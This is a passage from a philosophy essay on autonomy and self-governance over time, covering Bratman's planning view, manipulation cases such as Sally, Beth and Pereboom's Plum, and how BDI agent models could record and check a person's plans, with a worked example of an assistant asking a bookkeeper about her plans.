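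Tenenbaum doubts that self-governance over time supports rational requirements. Even if he is right, unity over longer periods could still be part of autonomy, because people like Frankfurt's wanton can lack autonomy without being irrational.

### Lives in separate segments

Millgram objects that a unified life may not even be desirable. In his essay on segmented agency, he stresses that people can specialise in one activity and later move to another with different standards of success. Suppose Marek is a trial lawyer for fifteen years and then becomes a hospice nurse. As a lawyer, he had a policy of giving no weight to the discomfort of the people he questioned. This policy served him well in court but would be terrible at a bedside. Even if it were part of the "cross-temporal spine" of his life, he would be better off giving it up.

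Marek's case counts against requiring unity across a whole life, which Bratman's model does not do. A person's plan sets the period over which she governs herself, and Marek may have had well-connected plans throughout each career. The philosopher Galen Strawson goes further than Millgram. As Ferrero describes his view, we would be better off living "episodically", as a series of selves who do not identify with one another.

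Ferrero does not think people have to live in either of these ways. He starts from the fact that a person can form, revise and act on intentions only in the present. She can therefore become estranged from a standpoint she held earlier merely because time passes. He thinks reminding herself that she is the same person will not help, because he denies that identity over time can explain a shared standpoint.

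On Ferrero's account, "temporal identification" overcomes the estrangement by having a person's earlier and later selves share one practical standpoint. He compares making a long-term plan to inviting one's future self to continue it as part of the same extended agent. People usually accept such invitations without noticing, and become aware of them only when something like a conversion or a major upheaval makes them question who they are.

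A person can also cooperate with her future self roughly as she would with a colleague. Ferrero imagines someone who lives from day to day and suddenly has to think about saving for a retirement decades away. He thinks it is up to her whether to identify with the old woman who will need the money or simply take that woman's interests into account as someone else's.

Lena and the person who lives from day to day both lack unity over long periods. But Lena wants her decision to last until tomorrow and cannot make it last, while the other person may be able to keep a decision she cares about. Levy's argument therefore supports the claim that autonomy requires some ability to make decisions last, while Millgram and Strawson cast doubt on whether people must use this ability to unify their whole lives. Someone who never makes long plans may be missing something useful, but her autonomy is not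 impaired as Lena's is.

### When values change for good

Lena returns to her old judgment every morning. Other changes are permanent, so the person may never regret them. Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman is a socialist who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document giving the land away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. His arrangement resembles a self-binding directive, except that the older man will be able to think clearly and will disagree because his ideals have changed, not because he is ill.

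Pettigrew discusses changes in values using a decision about whether to adopt a child. Someone who is now fairly content without children may know that becoming a parent would change what he values. If he decides by his present values alone, he ignores the values he would have as a parent living with the result, but if he decides only by those later values, he ignores the ones he has now. Pettigrew proposes that he use a weighted average of his past, present and future utilities, where a utility is a number for how good an option is by his values at a given time.

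The future value of an option is how good he would later find it if he chose it.

| | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| By his past values | 2 | 8 |
| By his present values | 5 | 6 |
| By his future values | 9 | 6 |

If his past, present and future values get equal weight, adopting scores about 5.3 and not adopting about 6.7, so he should not adopt. If the weights are instead 0.1 for the past, 0.4 for the present and 0.5 for the future, adopting scores 6.7 and not adopting 6.2, so he should adopt. Ignoring the past does not remove the problem, because he should then adopt if his present values get less than three quarters of the weight, and not if they get more.

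The result therefore depends on the weights, which the averaging formula does not supply. The formula also needs a common scale for utilities at different times, which is hard to find when the person's values have changed. In Bratman's terms, the man could settle the weights by adopting a self-governing policy about how much his past and future concerns should count. But this policy might change too. As a parent, he might think that his earlier wish for a quiet life should never have counted for much. The average can help him take other times into account, but he still has to decide from his present point of view.

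### When a change of mind is one's own

Bratman's account has to allow people to change their minds, or it would count stubbornness as autonomy. One of his principles, as Nefsky and Tenenbaum restate it, is that you ought to do what you earlier intended if you have confidently thought throughout that your grounds adequately support it. You can comply either by following through or by ceasing to think your grounds are adequate. If the man preparing to adopt learns that he is seriously ill, he may conclude that his grounds no longer support the plan, and dropping it would then be an exercise of self-governance.

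But the principle does not identify every failure, because Lena complies with it too. By the time she orders a drink, she no longer thinks her reasons for staying sober are adequate. Levy, following Holton, notes that every resolution has unstated exceptions. You can reasonably skip your morning run if the road is flooded, and perhaps have dessert on a special occasion. But you can also find more and more special occasions until you eat dessert most days. Lena may similarly decide that today was unusually stressful or that refusing would hurt her friend.

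Any one of these excuses might be a good reason. To tell whether she has revised her plan or just failed to keep it, we have to ask whether she would accept the same exception with no drink nearby, and whether her new judgment guides anything beyond that evening. If a stressful day is a good enough reason, she should be willing to say so the next morning and change her resolution. Someone who thinks it over for several weeks, decides that moderate drinking is fine, and then drinks moderately has changed her mind. This test uses facts about other times, but they might matter only as evidence of whether her judgment in the bar was sound.

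Bratman can also appeal to a higher-level plan that survives the change. The law student who switched subjects still planned to get a degree, and a lasting change of values can work the same way. Ferrero imagines a nobleman who gradually loses his socialism. In middle age he is more moderate, but he still supports some of his early projects and may regard his new views as a sensible development of the old ones. If he has kept a plan to improve the peasants' lives and now thinks schools would help them more than land, his change of mind is part of carrying out that plan.

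The old nobleman may share many commitments with the middle-aged one, and the middle-aged one with the young one, while the old and the young share none. Ferrero points out that integration, unlike continuity, does not always extend along such a chain. So the nobleman could govern himself in every decade of his life but not over his life as a whole.

One could try to restore unity over the whole life with a plan general enough to survive every change, such as a plan to do something worthwhile. Ferrero warns that this strategy may leave the unified self with almost no content. A plan to do something worthwhile would connect the young socialist with the old landlord, but also with almost anyone else. To explain why a change of mind is autonomous, a higher-level plan has to be specific enough to favour some changes over others. A sudden convert may have no such plan. If so, he can govern himself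 before his conversion and after it, but not over a period that includes it.

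## Manipulated people whose plans hold together

A sudden convert's values change without anyone intending it, but people can also change someone's values on purpose. The dean's brainwashers gave Beth her colleague Ann's devotion to philosophy, and on historical views she lost her autonomy because the devotion came from brainwashing. The planning view has to explain such cases by the connections between a person's plans, so on this view a manipulated person's autonomy depends on how many of those connections the manipulator leaves in place. None remain if the manipulator produces every thought separately, but all of them can remain if the manipulator arranges a whole life in advance.

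### Control from moment to moment

Suppose a neuroscientist produces each of Hugo's thoughts, desires and decisions by stimulating his brain, and always makes him want to be moved by the desire that does move him. Hugo then passes Frankfurt's test at every moment. Frankfurt responded to such cases by saying that the victim's history would be "utterly episodic and without inherent connectedness". Fischer and Ravizza replied in their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*, that "continuous manipulation is compatible with continuity and intelligibility". The neuroscientist could make Hugo decide on Monday to see the dentist, remember the decision on Thursday, and go.

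Both remarks can be true, because thoughts can form an intelligible sequence without causing one another. Hugo's intention on Thursday matches his decision on Monday, but the decision played no part in causing the intention. On the planning view, he therefore does not govern himself over the week. Neither would Clara if her neighbour's machine replaced her plan every morning.

Frankfurt cannot rely on this answer so easily. If only a person's current psychology matters, Hugo's episodic history should not count against him any more than Beth's brainwashing counts against her.

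Outside help with continuity need not undermine autonomy. Suppose Hugo makes his own decisions but forgets them overnight, and an implant stores them and revives each one on the right day. If he had decided to act on Friday instead of Thursday, the implant would have revived the intention on Friday. His later intentions still depend on his earlier decisions, so the implant works more like a diary than a means of controlling him.

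### An overnight change of values

Manipulators can also intervene once and then leave the person alone. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr retell Mele's story of Sally, an exceptionally kind woman. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys killing and deliberately got rid of his last reservations about cruelty. They leave her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, works out a plan, and kills him that afternoon.

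On the planning view, Sally does not govern herself over the week, and we can reach this verdict without knowing about the psychologists. Until last night, her policies about how to treat people regulated everything she arranged with them. Those policies are gone, along with the plans that depended on them, and she did not give them up for a reason.

This verdict is narrower than the one many people want. Sally's plan to kill George runs from the morning to the afternoon. During those hours her intentions are connected and none of her policies opposes them, so she may well meet Bratman's conditions for self-government. The planning view therefore explains what went wrong over the week as a whole, but it doesn't explain what was wrong that afternoon.

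According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on compatibilism, Bratman would likely say that manipulators violate a person's responsible agency when they break the connections between her present mind and her past. His own comments on *Responsibility and Control* suggest otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, quote his example of a neurosurgeon who operates on him without his knowledge and gives him a new hierarchy of desires that is strongly responsive to reasons. Bratman agrees that the surgeon deserves moral criticism, but he does not conclude from this that the patient isn't responsible. In his view, such cases show only that a "mere time-slice mesh" of desires is not enough for responsibility. The missing condition could be responsiveness to reasons rather than a proper history.

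Bratman adds that the verdict may depend on what reasons are. If all of a person's reasons derive from her own ends, it may matter that someone else implanted those ends. If some reasons hold whatever she wants, responding to them may be enough, however she came to do so. Fischer and Ravizza answer that how she came to respond to reasons matters in both cases. Their example is Mary, a long-standing supporter of abortion rights whom a surgeon secretly turns into an opponent. Mary would change her mind again if she recognised a good reason to, but they think her choices are not yet her own.

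Bratman's comments concern responsibility for an action, so they are compatible with the planning view of self-governance over time. The patient could be responsible for what he does after the operation without having governed himself over the period that includes it. But Bratman would apparently also have to hold Sally responsible for the murder if her new values respond to reasons strongly enough.

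### Changes without a manipulator

Perhaps we excuse Sally only because we are so ready to blame the psychologists. To test this, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was just as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house and changed her in the same way. Natalie also decides to kill her neighbour and does it. Nobody manipulated her, so if she isn't responsible, a manipulator's guilt cannot be the reason. The planning view implies that the two women have lost the same amount of self-governance, since the same connections broke.

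The current version of Mele's historical condition does not apply to both women. According to Mele, a person does not act freely, and is not responsible for what she does, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, manipulators suddenly and radically changed her values, without her consent and through no fault of hers, so that the act now attracts her.
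4. As a result, she either cannot bring herself to do anything else, or could do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones.

This covers Sally, at least if she had worked to become kind. It does not cover Natalie, because a storm is not a manipulator, although Mele could excuse her on other grounds. Cyr reads it as covering Beth too, but that is doubtful, because spending an evening reviewing a manuscript was probably never unthinkable to Beth.

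Mele is unsure whether people who have no past, such as Grete's duplicate, can be responsible, so he does not exclude them. In his example, scientists copy an adult's psychology into a human body they have kept unconscious for years. The resulting person lives for at most a minute and has one serious moral decision to make. Mele takes no position on whether this person is responsible for the decision. Requiring a past would settle the matter, but Mele thinks it would teach us very little about responsibility.

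Mele's condition overlaps with the planning view because it applies only to people whose new values break with values they had held for years. He considers such cases the most powerful objection to snapshot views of responsibility, especially if the victim had worked to shape her old values. The two positions disagree about whether the break is enough or someone must also have caused it.

If the break in a person's plans is enough to undermine autonomy, the planning view seems to imply that sudden converts lack autonomy too. Cyr discusses an argument by the philosopher Marcela Herdova that extends this problem to any major change of values. She argues that nobody can rationally choose such a change for the reasons that would justify it, because one has to undergo the change to appreciate those reasons. She infers that if manipulation reduces people's responsibility, so does any such change.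 Cyr agrees that the cases are alike, but thinks the convert is still responsible to a small degree.

For autonomy, this result is less harsh than it sounds, because many converts would agree that they did not govern themselves during their conversion, and they can still be glad of the change. In the Bible, a vision stops Paul on his way to Damascus to arrest Christians, and he later credits his new life to God's grace, not to his own planning.

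It is harder to accept that Sally has lost no more autonomy than a convert whose plans broke off just as completely. A defender of the planning view has to say that brainwashing is especially wrong because of what the psychologists did to Sally, not because she lost more self-governance than the convert. Bratman draws a similar distinction when he criticises the surgeon without concluding that her patient isn't responsible.

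### Beth a year later

In a longer version of Beth's story, Mele says the brainwashing did not affect what she had always valued most. After a year of a life organized around hard philosophical work, she thinks about her implanted values and embraces them as part of a package that supports this older concern. Cyr asks why she could not have done that on the first evening.

The planning view has an answer, because connected plans take time to build. By the following spring, Beth might have promised a book to a publisher, arranged her teaching around it and put off a sabbatical until it is finished. She governs herself over that year, even though her plans depend on values the dean chose for her. If the plans also serve her older concern, they may be connected with her life before the brainwashing.

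Fischer and Ravizza describe a different way to recover from manipulation. They say someone with a surgically implanted hierarchy of desires is not responsible at first but may become so, perhaps even soon after the operation, by taking responsibility for those desires. This might involve learning about the surgery and accepting the result. Fischer (2006) writes in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that in ordinary life, people gradually come to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame through their moral education.

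Suppose one version of Beth learns in the first week what the dean did, thinks it over and decides to keep her new values. Another version never finds out and builds on those values for ten years. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the informed Beth could be responsible within days. On the planning view, the uninformed Beth governs herself over the longer period. It seems odd that ten years of ignorance should contribute more to someone's autonomy than an informed decision. On the planning view, that decision can be a good starting point for new plans, but the discovery has no special weight.

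A related objection is that the more of her life the uninformed Beth builds around the dean's values, the better his scheme has worked, and the more autonomous she becomes on the planning view. A defender can reply with the example of a doctor whose parents pushed him into medicine. After thirty years of practice, his career may still be exactly what they wanted, yet he runs it himself. This reply shows that embedded plans can be a person's own, but plans can also become embedded because someone has lost the ability to question them.

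### One implanted urge

Some manipulators change much less about a person than Beth's do. In an example from Fischer and Ravizza's book, scientists implant in Judith, who has always been peaceful, a strong urge to hit a friend she is meeting for coffee. She could resist the urge if, for instance, resisting were the only way to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, but she has no such reason and gives in. Bratman thinks she is at fault because the urge was resistible. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe. They say her choice is not her own, in a sense they find difficult to specify.

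The planning view offers a way to specify it. Judith's plans and policies are intact, and hitting her friend goes against them. She came to have coffee, and she may have had a policy for years of never letting anger decide how she treats people. Her own standpoint therefore does not guide the blow, wherever the urge came from. This is compatible with Bratman's verdict, because people often deserve blame for giving in to desires they could have resisted. Frankfurt's later account could probably exclude the urge too, since in a passage Mele quotes, Frankfurt requires a person's desires to be fairly well integrated with the rest of her psychology.

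Derk Pereboom's best-known example is more difficult. In an early version, neuroscientists control a man's every decision by stimulating his brain directly. In a recent version, which De Marco and Cyr quote, the neuroscientists press a button once, just before Professor Plum thinks about his situation. This makes his reasoning so egoistic that he decides to kill someone called White, a decision he would not otherwise have made.

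Frankfurt's remark about episodic lives does not help here, because the rest of Plum's life is as connected as anyone's. If he has a policy of putting other people's lives before his own advantage, the murder violates it, and the planning view can treat him like Judith. But he may have no such policy, and White's death might advance several of his plans. The decision would then fit his standpoint reasonably well. The planning view would give us little reason to deny that he was governing himself, even though he would not have killed White without the neuroscientists' intervention.

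### Plans programmed from the start

Pereboom then varies the story. In one version, the neuroscientists act only early on, programming Plum with a psychology that will lead to the murder many years later. In another, nobody programs him, but the community that raises him trains him to be egoistic. In the last, Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that no change from one version to the next affects whether Plum is responsible. If the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control isn't responsible, he concludes, neither is the Plum who grows up normally, and so nobody is responsible in a deterministic world.

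His conclusion concerns responsibility, but the middle versions are the hardest cases for the planning view of autonomy. The Plum whose psychology was programmed early has decades of plans that grew out of one another, and he had no earlier standpoint for the neuroscientists to interrupt. In Mele's most extreme version, a goddess, Diana, creates a fertilised egg knowing that it will become Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. By then Ernie may have kept some policies for half his life. This is the encyclopedia supplement's objection to Bratman, in which a manipulator programs in every connection at the start.

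Slow manipulation of an adult creates a similar problem. Suppose Irina joins a reading group whose leader wants her money. He first persuades her to come every week, then to help run the meetings, then to see less of the friends who make fun of the meetings, and after eight years to sell her flat. Each plan grows out of the one before it. By the time she sells the flat, she may have few of the commitments she had when she joined, but that can also be true after eight years of ordinary change. The planning view therefore provides stronger grounds for objecting to overnight brainwashing than to slow manipulation.

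Historical views do not automatically do better. Mele's four-part condition does not apply to the Plum programmed early in life, because he never had long-standing values to erase. Mele does deny that some people who fall outside the condition are responsible, such as a badly behaved small child who acts kindly the morning after manipulators gave him kinder values. But that child at least had values of his own to lose. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible person to have taken responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a manipulator could arrange this too.

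Fischer has accepted much of what Pereboom's cases seem to imply. The supplement reports that in 2006 he granted that Plum is responsible in all three cases of manipulation, though not blameworthy in any of them. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* instead reports that he holds Plum responsible if the manipulation happened only at the beginning of Plum's life, but not if it was direct and immediate. On this second position, Fischer, a leading defender of a historical view, agrees with the planning view that early programming need not disqualify someone.

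### Accepting the verdict

A defender of the planning view could accept that Ernie and the programmed Plum govern themselves. Frankfurt takes this approach to responsibility. In his 2002 reply to Fischer, he argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether they are natural forces or another person's designs.

McKenna makes this easier to accept by going through Pereboom's cases in the opposite order, starting with the Plum who grows up normally. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should suspend judgment. If no step in the series makes a difference, as Pereboom says, she should also suspend judgment about the Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate. A similar argument about autonomy could begin with a woman whose selfish parents raised her to be selfish and who has since organised her life accordingly.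 If she governs herself, it is hard to see why someone designed by a scientist to have the same psychology would not.

Political autonomy similarly depends on who runs the country now. American occupation officials largely drafted Japan's 1947 constitution, but few people would deny that Japan has governed itself since the occupation ended.

But defenders of the planning view cannot use every defence that Frankfurt can. De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's suggestion that our discomfort about manipulated people is really about their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. This helps someone who holds Plum responsible but counts against someone who calls him autonomous. The defender has to say that the discomfort is about something else, such as other people using Plum for their own purposes. That is a real wrong, and one can hold that it is different from a failure to govern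 oneself. But many people would think that autonomy rules out being used in this way.

### Adding a condition on origins

Another option is to require that plans have an acceptable origin as well as the right connections, but it is hard to say which origins are acceptable. A ban on methods that bypass a person's capacities does not apply to Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any. A ban on deliberate design would apply to him, but parents also deliberately shape their children's values, and people usually outgrow that influence or make it their own.

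Ishtiyaque Haji's condition is more discriminating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires that a person's way of evaluating things developed in ways that helped her assess it and left her free not to act on it. A girl who is sweet because adults beat sweetness into her fails this condition. The Plum whose community trained him to be egoistic may also fail it, if the training was harsh enough. But a patient manipulator could instil values gently and encourage his victim's ability to assess them, so Haji may still have to count some programmed people as autonomous.

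Bratman questions whether the usual arguments show that a historical condition is needed. One of them appeals to people like the drunk driver who is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Bratman replies that such cases show only that history sometimes matters, and that a person's condition when she acts may be enough in other cases. Fischer and Ravizza concede that these cases do not settle the question, but they think it would be odd if history mattered only when someone cannot respond to reasons. This is not very odd, though, because if the driver cannot respond to reasons when he crashes, we have to look earlier for anything that could make him responsible.

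Some philosophers give history a more limited role. Vargas (2006), in *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, concludes that history sometimes matters, but less often than we might think. *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016) proposes a theory meant to capture what is most compelling about the examples that support historical views.

Adding even a modest condition on origins would mean giving up the middle position, because Felix could then count as less autonomous than Emil even though the two doctors' plans were connected in the same ways for fifteen years. The theory could still treat connections over time as necessary for autonomy, but it would be a historical view with an extra requirement, like Weimer's.

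### Asking how a person maintains her plans

The extra requirement in Weimer's theory may be useful without the historical part. According to Weimer, someone has an attitude autonomously only if she remains disposed and able to review it in light of new, relevant evidence. She must also be able to give it up if the review leads her to judge rationally that this would be best. He developed the condition by adjusting and combining proposals by Mele and Richard Arneson.

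Whether Irina can still question her devotion to the reading group is a fact about the years in which she has it, not about how she acquired it. A defender of the planning view could therefore require plans to be open to review for as long as they guide a person, without restricting where they came from. Plans can still be stable under this requirement, because it calls for review when new evidence appears, not whenever someone feels like reconsidering.

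This test would also separate people whom the planning view treats alike. If Irina has learned to regard every doubt as disloyalty, she does not maintain her plans autonomously, even if they are perfectly connected. If she would take her sister's worries seriously and could leave, she may govern herself even though the leader wanted her to stay. The test also distinguishes a Beth who has built her life around philosophy from one who can no longer imagine questioning it.

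One problem is that people review their values using their other values. If the dean's brainwashers replaced nearly everything Beth cares about, she may weigh the evidence honestly and still reach the conclusion they intended every time. Requiring her judgment to be rational helps only if some reasons do not depend on her present ends. Bratman thought our verdicts about manipulation might also depend on whether there are such reasons, so the maintenance condition does not avoid that question.

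The condition may also exclude too much. A father might be unable to stop loving his son even if he judged that he should, and it would be strange to conclude that his love is not his own. A defender of the planning view could apply the condition only to plans and policies, which people can usually give up. The father could then abandon his policy of paying his son's debts without having to stop loving him.

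The middle position can allow that the origins of an ambition are evidence about whether it suits the person. Suppose Felix, who has practised medicine for years, learns that a hypnotist implanted his ambition. He would have reason to reconsider whether medicine suits him, and he might find that it does. His history would then matter to his deliberation, but his autonomy would depend on his being able to take the discovery into account, not on his ambition having an acceptable origin.

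A sufficiently skilful manipulator can also create someone who meets the maintenance condition. Diana could design Ernie to be as willing and able to review his plans as anyone else. A defender who still refuses to ask about origins has to accept that Ernie governs himself. That verdict is at least easier to accept for Ernie than for someone who cannot question what the manipulator gave him. Diana knows in advance that Ernie will perform the act she wants, but in a deterministic world someone with enough knowledge could also predict the acts of people whom nobody designed.

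## How plans could be written down and checked by software

On the planning view, whether Clara or Lena governs herself depends on facts about her plans, such as when she made them and why she changed them. Someone could write these facts down, and software could check them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) did much of the groundwork in the 1980s and early 1990s, when they turned Bratman's theory of intention into designs for artificial agents.

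### Plans as a filter

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for the reasoning part of an agent with limited time to think. The agent cannot weigh every option at every moment, because the world may change before it finishes. In this design, the agent's existing plans save it most of that work.

Suppose an agent of this kind has Anna's plan to be at the dentist's at ten on Thursday. The plan is partial, so a "means-end reasoner" proposes ways of getting there, such as a taxi or a bus. An "opportunity analyzer" proposes options created by a change, such as a newly available appointment at the driving licence office at the same time. A "compatibility filter" then compares each option with the agent's plans. The taxi and the bus pass, so the agent deliberates about which to take. The licence appointment fails, and normally the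 agent gives it no further thought.

A "filter override" keeps the agent from being too rigid by specifying the conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. If Anna's licence were about to expire, the override might lead the agent to reconsider the dentist appointment, though it could still decide to keep it.

The override's sensitivity is hard to set. Bratman and colleagues imagine Rosie, a robot that sets out to replace the tube in a faulty computer display. If Rosie finds that the display only needs its contrast turned up, reconsidering saves an expensive tube. But if the old tube can be repaired, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the slightly better choice is worth. No design can avoid both kinds of mistake, because an agent that reconsiders less often wastes less time but misses more good alternatives.

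### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), used logic to define what it takes to be committed to a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their definition of a "persistent goal". In a shorter notation that leaves out the symbol for the agent, it is:

P(s) = G(s) ∧ B(¬s) ∧ [(B(s) ∨ B(□¬s)) ≺ ¬G(s)]

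P(s) means that the agent has s as a persistent goal, G(s) that she has chosen for s to come true later, and B(s) that she believes s. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □ means "always". The formula a ≺ b means that if b ever becomes true, a becomes true first.

Let s be "Anna has seen the dentist". The formula then means that Anna has chosen to see the dentist later and believes she has not done so yet. It also means that she will not give up this goal until she believes that she has seen the dentist or that she never will.

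This is too strict for most human plans. Suppose Anna's toothache was caused by a popcorn husk, and she removed it herself. She could still see the dentist, so she would have to keep that goal. Cohen and Levesque also describe a "relativized" commitment, which an agent may drop under other conditions specified in advance. Anna's condition could be that her tooth has stopped hurting.

The definition also suits projects better than policies, because a persistent goal has to be something the agent believes she has not achieved yet. Creel and colleagues discuss a related problem, noticed by Munindar Singh, that an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. They solve it by tying each action to its own outcome, as when a lumberjack wants a deeper cut from each stroke of the axe. Anna's policy of yearly check-ups could work the same way, with each spring's appointment as a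 separate goal under a standing rule.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compare three strategies for dropping intentions. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.)

| Strategy | How long the agent keeps an intention | If Anna followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Until she believes she has achieved it | She would keep trying to see her dentist after he had retired. |
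| Single-minded | Until she believes she has achieved it, or no longer believes she can | She would give up when he retired, but not because her tooth was fine. |
| Open-minded | Until she believes she has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal | She would give up once she no longer had the goal of going. |

An agent can also mix these strategies, for example by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Rao and Georgeff do not claim that their list is complete or that it describes realistic agents.

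None of the three strategies picks out the changes that matter on the planning view. Single-minded agents cannot drop a feasible plan even when they have a good reason to. Open-minded agents can drop a plan too easily. When Lena goes to the bar, she no longer has the goal of staying sober that evening, so she can abandon her resolution every night without breaking the open-minded rule. Telling her reversals from a real change of mind also requires knowing why the goal disappeared.

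### From a designed agent to an observed person

These models were specifications for artificial agents, although Cohen and Levesque thought theirs also approximated a theory of human action. Bratman later conjectured that designing artificial agents and explaining human action might require different theories of when to reconsider a plan.

A robot's designer can look up its plans and adjust its filter override, while someone observing Anna has only what she says and does. Bratman and colleagues note that an outside observer may be able to work out what an agent would have decided if it had reconsidered. But that decision would depend on the agent's beliefs and desires, which someone observing a person usually has to ask about or guess.

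A person's silence about a plan is also harder to interpret than a program's. A program keeps a plan in its memory until something removes it, but Anna might stop mentioning a plan because she has finished it, has forgotten it or has nothing more to say about it.

Unlike a robot's stored plans, which guide what it does, a record of Anna's plans only describes them and may be wrong. Software that enforced the record could hold her to a plan she had sensibly given up, much as the ropes held Ulysses to his earlier plan.

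The record also has to cover more than the present. In *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1988), Jon Doyle represents an agent's history as a sequence of states, each containing the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions at one instant. For simplicity, he treats those attitudes as about instantaneous states, though he says a proper treatment would use whole histories. A list of current intentions would be the same for Clara, who has planned since January to play in the concert, and Dora, who took up the plan again an hour ago. A record that distinguishes them has to date its entries and keep the old ones when something changes.

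### What the record would contain

Seven fields would cover most of what the planning view needs:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plan | What the person has decided, in her own words, and whether it is a single project or a policy |
| Parent plan | The larger plan that this one serves, if there is one |
| Date | When she made the plan, and when she changed it |
| Reason given | What she said in favour of the plan or the change |
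| Conditions for reconsidering | What she said would make her think again |
| Sub-plans | The steps she has settled on so far |
| How it ended | Completed, replaced, given up, lapsed or unknown |

The record has no field for whatever first caused the plan. A historical account would require one, and Felix's entry for his medical career would have to mention the hypnotist. The field for reasons is different because it contains what the person thinks counts in favour of the plan.

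Recent designs for software agents include several of these fields. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), each pending intention of an agent built on a large language model (LLM) has an identifier, an objective, an optional condition for acting on it, a label for whether it recurs, and references to the observations that support it. The system links later information to the intention without overwriting the original. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) comes closer to including a field for reasons. In its example, an agent sees that Ghadeh has requested $250. The record links the resulting belief to a desire to pay her, and that desire to an intention to pay.

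Other designs would need changes before they suited people. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent keeps its intentions in a stack, with the broadest at the bottom, and cannot close one while a narrower intention under it is still open. But Anna can cancel the dentist and forget to cancel the taxi. Software that checks a person's plans should allow this and point out the leftover taxi booking. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives each goal one of five statuses: not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or user error. A person's record also needs a status for plans she has deliberately given up.

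With these fields, software could run four checks:

- **Continuity:** an active plan has lasted since its starting date, without an unexplained break.
- **Consistency:** no two active plans conflict.
- **Coherence:** a plan that is due soon has the sub-plans it needs.
- **Stability:** each change comes with a reason, or meets one of the conditions for reconsidering.

The four checks can only find places where a person's plans seem incoherent. Passing all four would not prove that she governs herself, because the neuroscientist who produces each of Hugo's thoughts separately could make him say everything that a consistent record requires.

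### A worked example

Nora is an invented bookkeeper who talks to an AI assistant about her plans. Over six months she makes ten relevant remarks:

| Date | Nora's remark | Classification | Is the record enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | "I'm starting an evening course in accounting. I want a job with more responsibility." | New plan | Yes |
| 15 January | "Until I've paid the last course fee in December, I'll spend at most £100 a month on clothes." | Filling in | Yes |
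| 3 February | "I've picked the Tuesday class." | Filling in | Yes |
| 27 February | "I bought a £240 coat. I knew it broke my rule, and I wish I hadn't. The rule stands." | Yielding to temptation | Yes |
| 14 March | "My rent has gone up, so I'm cutting the clothes limit to £50." | Revision for a reason | Yes |
| 6 April | "A firm in Leeds has offered me a job. I can't rank it against staying here, but I've decided to stay." | New plan | Yes |
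| 9 April | "I'm taking the Leeds job after all." | Shuffling or revision for a reason | No |
| 20 April | "I'll be in Leeds on Tuesdays, so I've moved to the online class." | Revision for a reason | Yes |
| 18 May | "I spent £130 on boots. I needed them for work." | Yielding to temptation or revision for a reason | No |
| 6 July | "All my evenings are free now. Any ideas?" | Silent lapse, or no change at all | No |

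Two of the remarks only introduce new plans. The record contains enough information to classify five of the other eight, mostly because Nora gives her reasons.

It is enough for the coat because Nora says that she knew about the rule, regrets breaking it and still accepts it. But it does not show whether she governed herself in the shop. She may have thought all along that she should leave the coat, or briefly judged that a bargain like this was worth breaking the rule for.

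On 9 April Nora drops a decision she made three days earlier without saying why. The assistant could ask, "Has anything changed since you decided to stay?" If the firm has raised its offer, she has revised her plan for a reason. If nothing has changed and she still cannot rank the two jobs, she has shuffled. Her larger plan to find a job with more responsibility may still connect the two decisions, so the record needs a field for the parent plan.

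Her switch to the online class is easy to classify as a reasonable revision, since she cannot attend in person on Tuesdays. Like the law student who moved to tort law, she changes a sub-plan and keeps the larger one. But she has to switch only because she took the job in Leeds. If she took that job by shuffling, then a shuffle led to a reasonable revision.

To tell whether Nora really changed her mind or just made an excuse for the boots, we can ask, as with Lena, whether she would accept the same exception at another time. If Nora says work clothes should never have counted towards the limit, and keeps to this in later months, she has revised her rule. If she admits the next day that her old boots were fine, she probably gave in to temptation.

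In July she doesn't mention the course. She may have dropped it, finished it early or started a summer break, and the assistant can find out only by asking how it is going. If she has dropped it, her limit on clothes has lost its original purpose, so the assistant could ask whether she wants to keep it.

The wording of these questions matters because if the assistant asked whether a better salary had changed Nora's mind, she might accept that explanation without having thought of it before. It makes sense for the assistant to ask about a move to Leeds, but asking about every purchase would be tiresome, just as Rosie would waste her time by reconsidering every repair.

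### Extracting plans from conversation

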